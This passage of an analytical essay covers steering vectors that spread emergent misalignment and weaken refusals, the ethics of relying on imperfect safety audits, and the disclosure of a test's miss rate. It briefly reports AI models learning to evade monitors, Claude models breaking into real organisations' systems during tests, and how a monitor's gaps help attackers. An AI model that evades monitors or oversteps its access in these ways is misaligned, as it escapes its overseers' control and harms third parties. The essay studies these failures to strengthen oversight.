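A steering vector can also transfer the effects of bad training. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the kind of data that had produced emergent misalignment in earlier work. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests and added the average difference in activations to the original model.

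The original model gave no harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests. With steering, it gave coherent harmful answers to 23% of one set and 35% of the other, and these covered all 16 categories, including malware, financial advice and political campaigning. The fine-tuned model gave such answers to 20% and 29%. In all six models the team tested, steering did more damage than the fine-tuning it came from.

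The study's title somewhat overstates this result. Emergent misalignment appears in answers to innocent questions, but both of these test sets consist of harmful requests. The results show that the model refused harmful requests less reliably across many subjects, not that it had become malicious in ordinary conversation.

No sensible developer would steer a model towards insecure code on purpose, but a developer might take a vector from a model without knowing that some of that model's training data was bad. Using the vector could then spread the fault to another model that was never trained on that data.

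With good data, by contrast, steering did less harm than fine-tuning. A vector from a model fine-tuned on *secure* code produced no harmful answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them to 10% and 15% of the requests. The vector may have had little effect of any kind. Still, fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless, so a developer who rejects steering because of its side effects and fine-tunes instead may end up with a less safe model.

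Cao and colleagues also show how a developer could misread a low rate of harmful answers. In one series of tests, the rate rose to 37% as they increased the steering strength, then fell to zero at the highest strength, where only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent.

### Can developers predict the side effects?

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, argue that side effects are common but largely predictable before steering. They studied 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy and refusal, in three open models with between 4 and 12 billion weights. For each behaviour they could reliably steer, about 50 per model, they varied the steering strength and had another AI model score the answers, roughly 128,000 per model, on all 67 behaviours.

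Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Many were also unsurprising, since a single pattern, in which models became either more expansive or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Others would be hard to guess. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

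To forecast the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j, the team used only records of the unsteered model:

predicted effect = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ.

Here vᵢ is the steering vector, W estimates how a change at the steered layer affects a later one, and rⱼ is a probe that detects behaviour j at that later layer. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, 68–78% of forecasts were right about whether behaviour j would increase or decrease, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

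"Largely predictable" overstates these results. The tenth of cases that the forecast flagged included only about a fifth of the largest side effects, and flagging half of all cases still missed about a third of them. The forecast was also worse at predicting the size of an effect than a simple average of how much each behaviour had changed under other steering vectors. Such forecasts could help a developer decide what to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests.

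Ong and colleagues also disagree with Li and colleagues about the refusal direction, finding no sign that a vector's overlap with it predicted the vector's effect on refusal. The test conditions may explain the difference, because Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests, while Li and colleagues saw the clearest relationship with adversarial prompts. Both studies still imply that a developer should not treat low overlap as evidence that a vector is safe. The vectors in the audit kept most of their effect after the researchers removed the overlap.

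The forecasts also depend on an AI judge's scores. When a person rated answers for 15 of the main behaviours without seeing those scores, the ratings closely matched the scores for only four behaviours.

### Larger models and deployed systems

All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, some of them several years old. It is unclear whether the effects grow with size. The larger Qwen models in the audit were more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. But under the same adversarial prompt, steering changed harmful compliance by an average of 20.6 points in the 14-billion-weight model and 12.7 points in the 32-billion-weight model.

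Little is publicly known about whether leading companies steer the models their customers use, but *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which a probe that needs little compute screens for attempts to get around safeguards before other checks. This probe might stop a harmful request that a steered model would answer. But if the probe reads activations after the layer where the steering happens, the added vector could cause errors in the probe as well as the model. If the probe screens the request itself, placing it before that layer would avoid this.

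Anthropic has steered its models in safety tests, where side effects could distort the findings. For example, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, some of the misconduct that appeared may have come from weakened refusals. Anthropic's comparison with random features does not rule this out, because side effects vary so much between steering directions.

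## If a tool may backfire, should a developer hold back from using it or relying on it?

A developer should usually keep using an inspection tool that may backfire, but should not release a model just because the tool found no problems. This advice is good only for a developer that will follow it. Philosophers disagree about what people ought to do when they could follow good advice but won't.

### Three outcomes

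Suppose a developer has a standard for release, meaning the highest chance of a bad model that it will accept. Let the standard be 6.25%, the break-even point in the earlier example, and let the developer have an audit that catches 40% of bad models. Three outcomes are possible:

| What the developer does | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs the audit, corrects the faults it finds, and keeps its standard | +2 |
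| Skips the audit and holds the model back | 0 |
| Runs the audit and releases any model that passes | −0.9 |

The −0.9 comes from the earlier example, in which 6.9% of the models that passed were bad. The +2 is an assumed benefit from correcting what the audit finds.

Suppose that if this developer ran the audit, it would end up in the last row. Its executives could read a clean report, remember how much the audit misses, and hold the model back. But they have a deadline, and they would in fact release the model. Should the developer run the audit?

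### Professor Procrastinate

The standard philosophical example has the same structure. Holly Smith devised it in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in their 1986 paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. In their version, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off, and the review will come very late or never, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone else can review the book.

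The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main answers. According to *actualism*, people ought to choose the option that would turn out best, given what they would go on to do. Procrastinate should therefore decline. According to *possibilism*, people ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action they could take over the rest of their lives. Procrastinate could accept and write the review, so he should accept. Actualism therefore implies that the developer should skip the audit, while possibilism implies that the developer should run it.

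The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from obligations because of their own vices. It requires a company that would use an audit well to run it, but not a company that would misuse the same audit. The view can also recommend terrible acts. *Actualism Has Control Issues* (Cohen and Timmerman 2016) describes a killer called Dexter in a room with three innocent people. He could leave them all unharmed, but if he spared Vince he would kill the other two, so a simple version of actualism implies that he ought to kill Vince.

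However, actualism does not excuse every careless company. It excuses the developer in the example from the audit only because that developer would hold the model back if it didn't run one. A developer that would release the model either way does better with the audit, so actualism requires it to run one.

Possibilism has the opposite problem, because it can require a choice that will end in disaster. Even if the third outcome were a catastrophe instead of a loss of 0.9, possibilism would still imply that the developer ought to run the audit, since it could keep its standard afterwards. Possibilists reply that people also have conditional duties. The developer's unconditional duty is to run the audit and keep its standard, but given that it won't keep its standard, it ought to skip the audit. That seems right, though a developer that knows its own habits would then follow the same advice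 an actualist would give.

The actualists Jackson and Pargetter held that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, accepting would not lead to failure, so he would have had no duty to decline. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a post on the same philosophy blog, sides with actualism about how to evaluate a choice but argues that part of the remaining dispute is merely verbal. Everyone can agree that declining is better than accepting and failing, and that accepting and writing is better than either.

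### What the developer can secure now

An intermediate view, *securitism*, counts only the courses of action that an agent can now ensure. In Cohen and Timmerman's version, an act is under someone's control if they could form intentions now that would lead them to do it. Cohen and Timmerman imagine Suzy, a sadistic doctor whose patient will recover fully after two injections of one drug and partly after two injections of another. Any other combination kills him. If Suzy gave the first injection of the better drug, she would withhold the second. She owes him the full cure if she could resolve now to give both injections and the resolve would last. Otherwise, she should give him the weaker drug, because a partial cure is the best she can secure.

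On this view, the developer has to ask whether anything it could do today would make it keep its standard after a clean result. If so, it should do that and run the audit; otherwise, it should skip the audit and hold the model back. Critics object that this still excuses people whose vices are strong enough to defeat any resolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some attempts to answer them. Michael McKinsey ranks a person's duties by how good the outcomes are. On his account, a developer that audits and then relaxes its standard fails in two duties, while one that skips the audit and holds back fails in only one. Timmerman and Cohen distinguish a moral "ought" from a practical one that takes people's failings into account and may recommend a lesser wrong now to prevent a worse one later. Either way, a developer that skips the audit because it doesn't trust itself may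 be choosing sensibly, but it doesn't deserve praise for caution.

Real developers rarely know for certain what they would do. *Probabilism*, an alternative to both main views, is meant for agents whose future choices are still open. A simple way to allow for such uncertainty is to weight the outcomes by their chances. If p is the chance that the developer would keep its standard, running the audit is worth

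2p − 0.9(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 31%. If relaxing the standard would cost 20 instead of 0.9, p would have to be above 91%. A developer with a poor record should therefore be more reluctant to trust itself as its models become more dangerous.

### Can a company plead its own weakness?

A company that can bind itself in advance cannot reasonably use its predicted weakness as an excuse for skipping an audit. Before the audit begins, it can write down what it will do after each result. It can also give a veto to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch, or sign a contract that lets an outside auditor delay a release. Professor Procrastinate has only his own resolve to rely on. If a company can make a commitment that will hold, actualists, possibilists and securitists should all recommend making it and then running the audit, so their disagreement does not affect the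 decision.

The commitment has to be hard for the company to drop. After the sycophantic update to ChatGPT, OpenAI promised to block launches based on its testers' judgement, even when user data looked good. Such a promise helps, but the executives who made it can waive it, perhaps under the same pressure that led to the original mistake. The commitment also has to set a good rule. The company in the earlier example faithfully followed its rule of releasing any model with less than an 8% chance of being bad, and it was worse off because that threshold was too high.

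People within a company also have different powers. A safety researcher may expect executives to misuse a clean result and be unable to stop them. She has to plan around their decision, and might reasonably refuse to sign a summary that they would treat as clearance. The company cannot use the same excuse, because it could give her the authority to stop them.

An outside toolmaker's position is more like hers. It can't decide for its customers, so it has to consider how they are likely to react, and even possibilists agree about this. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, gives the example of a contrary child who always does the opposite of what we say. If lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. Likewise, a toolmaker that expects customers to treat a pass as proof of safety should count the resulting releases against supplying the tool. But it should also consider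 that some customers would have released their models untested. In the earlier example, even a badly overrated test did more good than harm if there was more than a 15% chance that the developer would have released anyway. The toolmaker could improve on that by designing the tool to report only faults, with no overall safety score.

A regulator has less excuse than a toolmaker, because it can change what developers do. If it requires an audit but says nothing about the release decision, companies may treat a pass as legal permission to release. It could also rule that a pass is not enough. If it lacks the power or staff to enforce that rule, it should consider, before requiring the audit, how many developers would have held back from release without one.

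### The parallel with geoengineering

Climate researchers have argued for years about a similar case, solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting more sunlight, for instance with particles released high in the atmosphere. Opponents say that even research on it creates a *moral hazard*, because governments that expect a technical remedy will cut emissions more slowly. The term comes from insurance, where people with fire cover may take less care to prevent fires.

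In a 2010 talk, *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering*, the philosopher Benjamin Hale examined fifteen versions of the moral hazard argument against geoengineering and concluded that none is strong enough by itself to justify rejecting the technology. He also published a chapter on the argument, *The World that Would Have Been* (2012). His main point is that moral hazard is only a tendency to take more risk when protected, which is not always wrong, so anyone who objects to it must separately explain what makes it wrong. If the wrong lies in the harm, a technology that removes the harm seems to remove the wrong. If it lies in greed, hubris or shifting the burden to others, the objector has to defend a claim about greed, hubris or fairness, and talk of moral hazard will not persuade people who reject that claim.

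Hale's demand can be met in the case of AI, where the wrong usually lies in the harm and in who bears it. Releasing more models because an audit has improved is not wrong in itself, but it is wrong if the audit doesn't justify the releases, or if the added danger falls on people who get little of the benefit. Morrow (2014), in *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, similarly argues that effective geoengineering might justify cutting emissions somewhat less, but that a large or badly planned reduction in effort could end worse than if nobody had done the research. Reynolds (2015), in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, adds that if the aim is to minimise climate risk, the concern that research will weaken efforts to cut emissions does not justify restricting it.

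People who agree that a technology must not "delay" other efforts may still disagree about what counts as delay. In *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, Clark (2025) distinguishes between emitting more than would be cost-effective once geoengineering is available and emitting more than would have been right without it. A standard type of economic model recommends slower cuts when geoengineering is an option, so a rule against the first kind of delay permits more emissions than a rule against the second. Clark derives a difference of about 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from one such model, or roughly 15 years of current emissions.

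"Keeping the same standard" for AI releases has the same ambiguity. It could mean accepting the same chance of releasing a bad model as before, in which case a better audit allows more releases, or it could mean releasing only what would have been acceptable without the audit. Under the second reading, a good audit result never justifies releasing a model the developer would otherwise have held back, however reliable the tool. The first reading seems better when the tool's accuracy is well established. Otherwise, the second is safer.

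Clark favours the stricter reading for the climate because slower emissions cuts would leave later generations dependent on geoengineering. They would have to keep it running while they removed the extra carbon, or face a sudden rise in temperature. She condemns using it to delay cuts, but not researching it. A company can also become dependent on a safety tool. If it gives its models wide access to its systems because a monitor reads their chains of thought, it will find that access hard to withdraw when the chains of thought become less informative.

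The case for doing the research anyway is that it may show the remedy doesn't work. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, give the example of proposals to fertilise the ocean with iron so that algae would absorb carbon dioxide. More than a dozen field experiments, which critics had feared would build enthusiasm, cast doubt on the method, and policymakers lost interest. Bodansky and Parker argue that without these experiments, governments might have relied on untested claims and tried the method on a large scale in a crisis. Their other example is weaker. British emissions fell by more than 30% in the years after a prominent 2009 report on climate intervention, but as they acknowledge, nobody knows how far emissions would have fallen without the report.

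Some researchers have reported the reverse of moral hazard. In a study that Bodansky and Parker describe, people who read about climate intervention became slightly more concerned about climate change. *Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2022) suggests that opponents of geoengineering should use this reaction to draw attention to the underlying problem. *From Moral Hazard to Risk-Response Feedback* (Jebari, Andrews and colleagues, 2021) argues that the concept of moral hazard is not useful in this debate. The evidence concerns the public and governments, though, and an AI company with a product to launch has a more direct interest in reassurance.

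This debate gives good grounds for testing AI control tools thoroughly, but weaker grounds for relying on them. Trials of lie detectors and sparse autoencoders have produced many disappointing results, which should make developers less likely to overrate these tools. Morrow and Svoboda observe in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory* that the strongest arguments for geoengineering assume the world will fail to do what justice requires. A scientist who proposes geoengineering because governments are failing is planning around other people's conduct, but a government that proposes it because it expects to miss its own targets is planning around its own, as Procrastinate does. A developer that cites its own haste as a reason to rely on these tools is in the same position as that government.

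### Four kinds of restraint

A developer can hold back by not using a tool, not training on its results, not counting a clean result as grounds for release, or not deploying the model. These options differ in what the developer gives up and in which kinds of backfire they protect against. Not deploying protects the public from all of them, so the table compares the other three.

| How the tool backfires | Not using it | Not training on its results | Not counting clean results |
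|---|---|---|---|
| People overrate a clean result | Prevents this, but loses the alarms | No help | Prevents this |
| A tool that works leads people to take more risk | Prevents this, but loses the protection | No help | Helps in part |
| A model learns to evade a monitor | Prevents this, but loses the monitor | Prevents most of this | Limits the damage |
| Corrective training hides a fault | Leaves the fault in the open | No help | Limits the damage |
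| Steering weakens other safeguards | Prevents this | No help | Limits the damage |

Developers have the most reason to avoid shaping tools, because these can do damage by themselves. If a developer cannot check the training data of the model a steering vector came from, and has no time to repeat its safety tests, it should not use the vector. An inspection tool can do harm only through how people act on its results, so a developer that can control its own response need not give it up.

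Corrective training is a harder case because it usually improves a model, even when it leaves a fault that the usual tests miss. Leaving a model uncorrected keeps its faults visible but does not fix them. This is worth doing only if the developer would hold back the faulty model but release the corrected one because it passed the usual tests. A developer can do better by correcting the model and not treating the usual tests as proof that the correction worked.

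Keeping a tool's results out of training preserves the tool for later checks, though it doesn't improve a test that was weak from the start. A developer that finds a fault with the tool then has to correct it by other means, as Anthropic does with separate tests and training examples. Developers can also break this restraint without noticing more easily than any other, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did when their reward programs read chains of thought. There is still dispute over how far it should extend to tools that read a model's internals.

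If a developer refuses to count clean test results as a reason to release a model, false reassurance from those tests can't lead to a release. This rule works less well against risk compensation, which needs no formal decision. Anthropic's staff gave Claude Mythos Preview more access and less supervision as they came to find it reliable, and a rule about releases would not have stopped them. To be effective, the rule would also have to cover changes in access and supervision.

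Not deploying a model sacrifices more than any other option, because it gives up all the good that a sound model would do. It also doesn't protect everyone. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic ran before release, and early versions of Mythos Preview caused trouble inside the company. Holding a model back is still right when a bad release would do great harm and the developer's only reason for confidence is a test it has no good grounds to trust. The cautious developer in the opening example was in this position, and it was right to hold back before it had the test.

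### Letting alarms count but not clean results

Under a one-sided rule, an alarm can stop a release but a clean result cannot justify one. A developer that obeys the rule will never release a model that it would have held back without the test, so false reassurance can't add to the danger, whatever the test's true sensitivity. A developer in a hurry still gains as much from the bad models that the test catches as it would without the rule, and a cautious one still holds back.

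The rule of learning from alarms but never from clean results is wrong as an account of what to believe. If an alarm raises the chance that a model is bad, a clean result has to lower it. Someone who followed the rule would grow steadily more pessimistic whatever the models were like. The rule is defensible only as a limit on how people may act on a result, when they are likely to give slight reassurance too much weight.

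Holding back can make outcomes worse even when a tool may backfire. In the earlier example, a developer whose audit really did catch 90% of bad models would give up a gain of 6.6 per model by ignoring every clean result. False alarms also add up across tests. If a developer runs ten independent tests that each wrongly flag 10% of good models, and blocks a release after any alarm, it will block 65% of good models.

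An alarm should not always stop a release, either. Suppose only 1% of models are bad. Releasing all of them untested is worth 8.4 on average. Blocking every model that the 40% audit flags reduces the average to 8.0, because a flagged model has only a 3.9% chance of being bad, which is below the break-even point. The developer should investigate the alarm and block the release if the investigation finds a problem.

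A subtler problem is that test results can now only count against release, so a company that wants to release has a reason to run fewer tests. A second rule should therefore set in advance which tests the company will run. The company also needs some other basis for releasing anything. It could rely on limits to what the model can access, or on a gradual launch that it can reverse. OpenAI was able to reverse its sycophantic update, but reversing a launch doesn't help if the harm is done in the first hour.

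A reasonable compromise is for developers to rely on clean results only as far as they have shown that the test works. Catching four out of four representative bad models was enough to suggest a sensitivity above 46%, but showing with the same confidence that it is above 90% would require catching 29 out of 29. Until developers have such evidence, they should give clean results no weight when deciding whether to release a model. Few tests for hidden dispositions are likely to meet this condition soon, because even a handful of suitable models is hard to find.

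### One signal among several

Today's tools may be worth developing even if their clean results deserve little weight. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who helped write the paper on the difficulty of evaluating deception detectors, argued in 2025 that dismissing the tools for that reason expects too much of them. He was answering a common argument, which he had once accepted, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards because a deceptive AI could fake good behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing.

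Nanda thinks this holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either, because even its best tools make errors. He doubts that either approach will become reliable enough for systems far more intelligent than people without a major breakthrough. Reliable enough might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. But he says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

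Nanda concludes that developers should build the best collection of imperfect checks they can. They could read a model's chain of thought, edit it so that the model believes it has concluded it isn't being tested, question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that tempt the model to reveal its intentions. Interpretability would add a signal with different errors from the other methods. The aim would be to raise the chance of catching a misaligned model and make deception riskier for it, without expecting near-certainty. He also expects such checks to be most useful with systems that are powerful but not superintelligent, since these should be easier to control.

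Nanda's argument is a strong one for using imperfect tools, and it fits the one-sided rule, since each added check is another chance to raise an alarm. It is weaker as an argument for relying on them, because checks that miss the same problems add little to one another. His case depends on the tools making different errors, which developers have to measure rather than assume. It is also most persuasive for companies that will build and release powerful systems anyway. If a company would otherwise wait, having more checks can give it the confidence to go ahead.

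### When leaving a tool unused is negligent

Negligence means failing to take the care that others can reasonably expect. Suppose a developer plans to release a model whether or not it runs a test that might reveal a serious fault. If it can afford the test and could act on the result, it has no good reason to skip it. In the running example, even the 40% audit improves the outcome for such a developer by 5.1 per model. The possibility of false reassurance is no defence, because the developer would have released the model anyway.

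The case for using a tool that may backfire is often clearest when the tool monitors a model in use. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was not running the monitoring that it thinks would probably have caught its agents. The agents were already at work, so leaving the monitoring off did not make anyone more cautious. Unless there was an obstacle to running it, such as a serious technical fault, it is hard to see how leaving it off protected anyone.

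A company is also negligent if it avoids a test because it fears what the test will find. It is negligent, too, if it skips a test by citing its tendency to over-trust results, when it could have bound itself to a stricter rule. Skipping the test may have been right at the time, as Procrastinate may be right to decline, but the company should have dealt with the tendency earlier. A company that leaves a tool unvalidated for years and then says it cannot rely on it is negligent in the same way.

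A developer can justify not using a tool when the tool does damage that the developer can't measure or repair, as with an unchecked steering vector. Holding back is also defensible when the developer would learn almost nothing from the test, or when skipping it keeps a dangerous model out of use and no commitment would achieve the same. A company that gives this last reason should be able to identify the models it has held back.

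## What must a developer disclose about an unreliable tool, and does disclosure help?

A developer that releases a model after a clean test result should disclose how often the test misses the fault it looks for, because people exposed to the model can't otherwise tell how much to trust the result. Neither California's AI safety law nor the White House accord requires developers to disclose this figure. Experiments on human advisers show that disclosure can backfire, so how developers disclose the figure matters.

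### Why outsiders need the error rate

Suppose a hospital is considering a model whose developer reports finding no evidence of deception. The hospital thinks one such model in ten is deceptive, and it knows that the test wrongly flags 10% of honest models. What it should conclude depends on the test's sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Chance that a model that passes is deceptive |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
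| 40% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 10% |

The developer's statement is true in every row, but in the last one it is worthless.

With two published figures, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f, readers can do this calculation from any starting opinion:

odds of deception after a pass = odds before × (1 − s)/(1 − f).

If s is 40% and f is 10%, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is deceptive by 0.67. Someone who thought 30% of such models were deceptive should now think 22%, and someone who thought 2% should now think 1.3%. The developer may be unable to settle their disagreement about how common deception is, but both have weighed the test result correctly.

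The developer owes people these figures even if it never advertises the test result. It relied partly on the test when it exposed them to a risk, and usually nobody else can measure how good the test is. Customers who know the figures can run their own checks, limit what the model has access to, or choose a different model. A company whose systems an AI agent breaks into has none of these options, so regulators and insurers need the figures too. Disclosure does not make a reckless release acceptable, because many of the people at risk never agreed to the risk.

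### What a useful disclosure contains

The most important disclosure is the test's record on models with known faults. The developer should report how many of these the test caught, how many sound models it wrongly flagged, and how the faulty models came about, since a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. It should give counts as well as percentages. Catching 4 models out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, while catching 40 out of 100 narrows that to 30–50%. A developer that has never tried its test on faulty models should say that it doesn't know how often the test misses them.

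Readers also need to know what the developer did not test. The developer can't list faults it has never thought of, but it can state how long the test sessions lasted, what tools the model had and which kinds of task the tests left out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if major risks fall outside an evaluation, customers might mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells such evaluations, but the warning is sound no matter who does the evaluation.

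If the developer trained the model on the tool's signal, even by accident, earlier measurements of the tool's sensitivity may no longer hold. The developer should disclose any such training and explain how it checked for accidental cases. It should also report how many versions of the model it tested before one passed.

The developer should state what test result would have stopped the release, and when it decided this. That gives outsiders some evidence of what the developer would have done without a good result. If no result would have stopped the release, the developer should not cite the test as a reason for going ahead.

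Someone outside the company should check these statements. The developer should name the checkers and disclose who paid them, what they could examine, whether they helped design the test, and whether they were free to publish unfavorable findings.

A developer might compress all this into one sentence: "We found no evidence of deception." With invented figures, a better version would be:

> Our audit did not flag this model for deception, but it caught only 8 of 20 models that an outside firm, which we paid, had trained to deceive. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 20 honest models. If one model in ten were deceptive, about 7% of the models that passed the audit would be deceptive. We did not test working sessions longer than an hour. We did not train on the audit's results, and this was the first version we audited. We had decided beforehand to delay the release if the audit flagged the model,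 but we do not treat a pass as grounds for release.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of jars of coins. The advisers could examine the jars more closely than the people they advised, and some earned more when the guess was high. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing this conflict of interest could make the advice more biased, and that people who knew about the conflict still did not discount the advice enough.

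Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the extra bias. An adviser who expects the listener to be sceptical may exaggerate more to make up for it. Disclosure can also make advisers feel they have done their moral duty and are now free to push their own interests. If an adviser raises the suggested value by $4 after disclosure and the listener subtracts only $2 more than before, the final guess is $2 higher than without disclosure.

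*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second set of experiments by the same researchers. They examined both of these motives and again found that disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect. One remedy, showing biased advice next to unbiased advice, helped people discount the biased advice.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In their study, advisers told clients about the values of different coin jars. The advisers had an incentive to talk up one jar, but also a reputation to protect. Competition is less likely to protect the customers of AI companies, because a model's hidden disposition may go unnoticed for years, and customers can't punish the developer until they discover it.

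Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that those results carry over to practice. They argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a financial interest in a treatment may sincerely believe in it. AI developers are probably more like the doctor, since those who publish a clean audit usually believe it.

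A developer could react to disclosure much as the advisers did. It might describe its safeguards more favourably because it expects sceptical readers, or feel entitled to release a doubtful model because it has been frank about the tests. But a listener who learns of an adviser's conflict of interest knows only that the advice may be too high, whereas a reader who knows a tool's miss rate can judge how far to discount a clean result. Outsiders can also repeat the measurement, so the developer would find it harder to exaggerate. These are reasons to expect publishing error rates to work better than declaring conflicts of interest, though the coin-jar experiments did not test this. The developer should do the final calculation for its readers, as in the sample statement, because many won't do it themselves.

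Disclosure is also a popular remedy, which is a reason to be wary of it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include it. If a developer and its regulator both treat publishing a tool's miss rate as enough, the public may get only a warning when the release should have been delayed.

### Unread warnings and help for attackers

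Most people won't read a long safety document, just as most participants in Kim's experiment never opened a link to an AI's sources. A short warning at the right moment can still work, as it did in the apartment experiments. A developer should therefore state the tool's miss rate in the same sentence as any clean result, including in summaries for its own executives.

A disclosure can also protect people who never read it. If a few specialists study the details and publish what they find, customers and journalists can rely on those findings. The specialists need much more information than a customer does, so one document will seldom serve both.

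A more detailed disclosure can also help someone defeat the test. An attacker who learns that a monitor doesn't check long sessions will use long sessions, and a model might learn the same thing if the disclosure ends up in its training data. But if the developer keeps everything secret, the public can't judge the test, and determined attackers may find the gap anyway. A developer can instead publish how often the test fails and the broad kinds of task it omits, and give reviewers the prompts and exact gaps in confidence. The overall failure rate helps an attacker very little because it doesn't show which attempts would succeed.

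Developers might also use security as an excuse for hiding poor results. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, offers a partial safeguard. It lets developers remove material from required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what they removed and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

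Another objection is that disclosure can be unfair to the companies that do it. A developer that reports catching 8 out of 20 deceptive models may lose customers to a rival that reports only a clean result, even if the rival's test is worse. This gives the honest developer a reason to stop measuring, which is an argument for requiring all developers to report what share of deceptive models their tests catch.

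### What an outside reader changed

Outside review improved OpenAI's account of how its graders had accidentally seen chains of thought. OpenAI sent an early draft to Redwood Research, whose reviewer struggled to evaluate key claims because the draft left out crucial information. OpenAI then edited the post to answer the reviewer's most important questions.

The review also found that OpenAI's evidence could miss small effects. OpenAI compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not, to find out whether seeing it had changed the scores. But graders that could not see it might disagree with one another 3% of the time just because their instructions differed slightly, so the comparison could miss a change in 1% of scores. Redwood Research suggested publishing the average difference between the two kinds of grader as a share of the normal variation in rewards,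 which would show how much influence the chain of thought could have had.

Whether a 1% effect matters depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI did not disclose because it is commercially sensitive. The reviewer called this the most important fact missing from the post. The reviewer roughly guessed that training had involved ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If so, OpenAI's comparison could have missed an effect on up to 1.5 billion tokens.

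The reviewer judged OpenAI's post by three standards, which would also suit other safety disclosures. The post looks very reasonable if readers assume that every gap has an innocent explanation, and a bit worse if they ignore claims for which OpenAI shared no evidence. It is not convincing if they assume that OpenAI selected its evidence to persuade them. The reviewer still mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions.

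This is good evidence that review before publication can improve a disclosure, though it is only one case. OpenAI chose who saw the draft, and Redwood Research says it hopes to do more such reviews. Both could tempt a reviewer to be gentle, though the published criticisms suggest that this review was not especially gentle. It still depended on OpenAI's willingness to share the draft, and a company with worse news might not have shared one with anyone.

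### What current rules require

California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before or when they release such a model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a general framework that explains, among other things, how they review those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model.

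None of these requirements makes a developer disclose a test's error rate. A developer could comply by summarising a clean result and adding that an outside firm had helped. The law also concerns catastrophes, defined as single incidents that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A test for the kind of flattery seen in the 2025 ChatGPT update would normally fall outside it.

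One provision might cover error rates indirectly. The California Legislature forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could have trouble claiming the exception if it published a clean test result but left out that it had measured the test's sensitivity at 40%. One that had never measured the sensitivity might find it easier to argue good faith, so the rule gives companies little incentive to find out how poor their tests are.

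The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. They may comply by other means, but the Act's obligations are binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce them, which include recalling models, begin on 2 August 2026.

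According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods for bringing out what a model can do. These methods must minimise the risks of underestimating the model's abilities and of the model deceiving its testers, and must match the abilities of people who might misuse it. These requirements address the causes of missed faults in more detail than the Californian law or the accord does. But the appendix does not require companies to measure how many faults they still miss, so a company could use the best available methods and still not know its miss rate.

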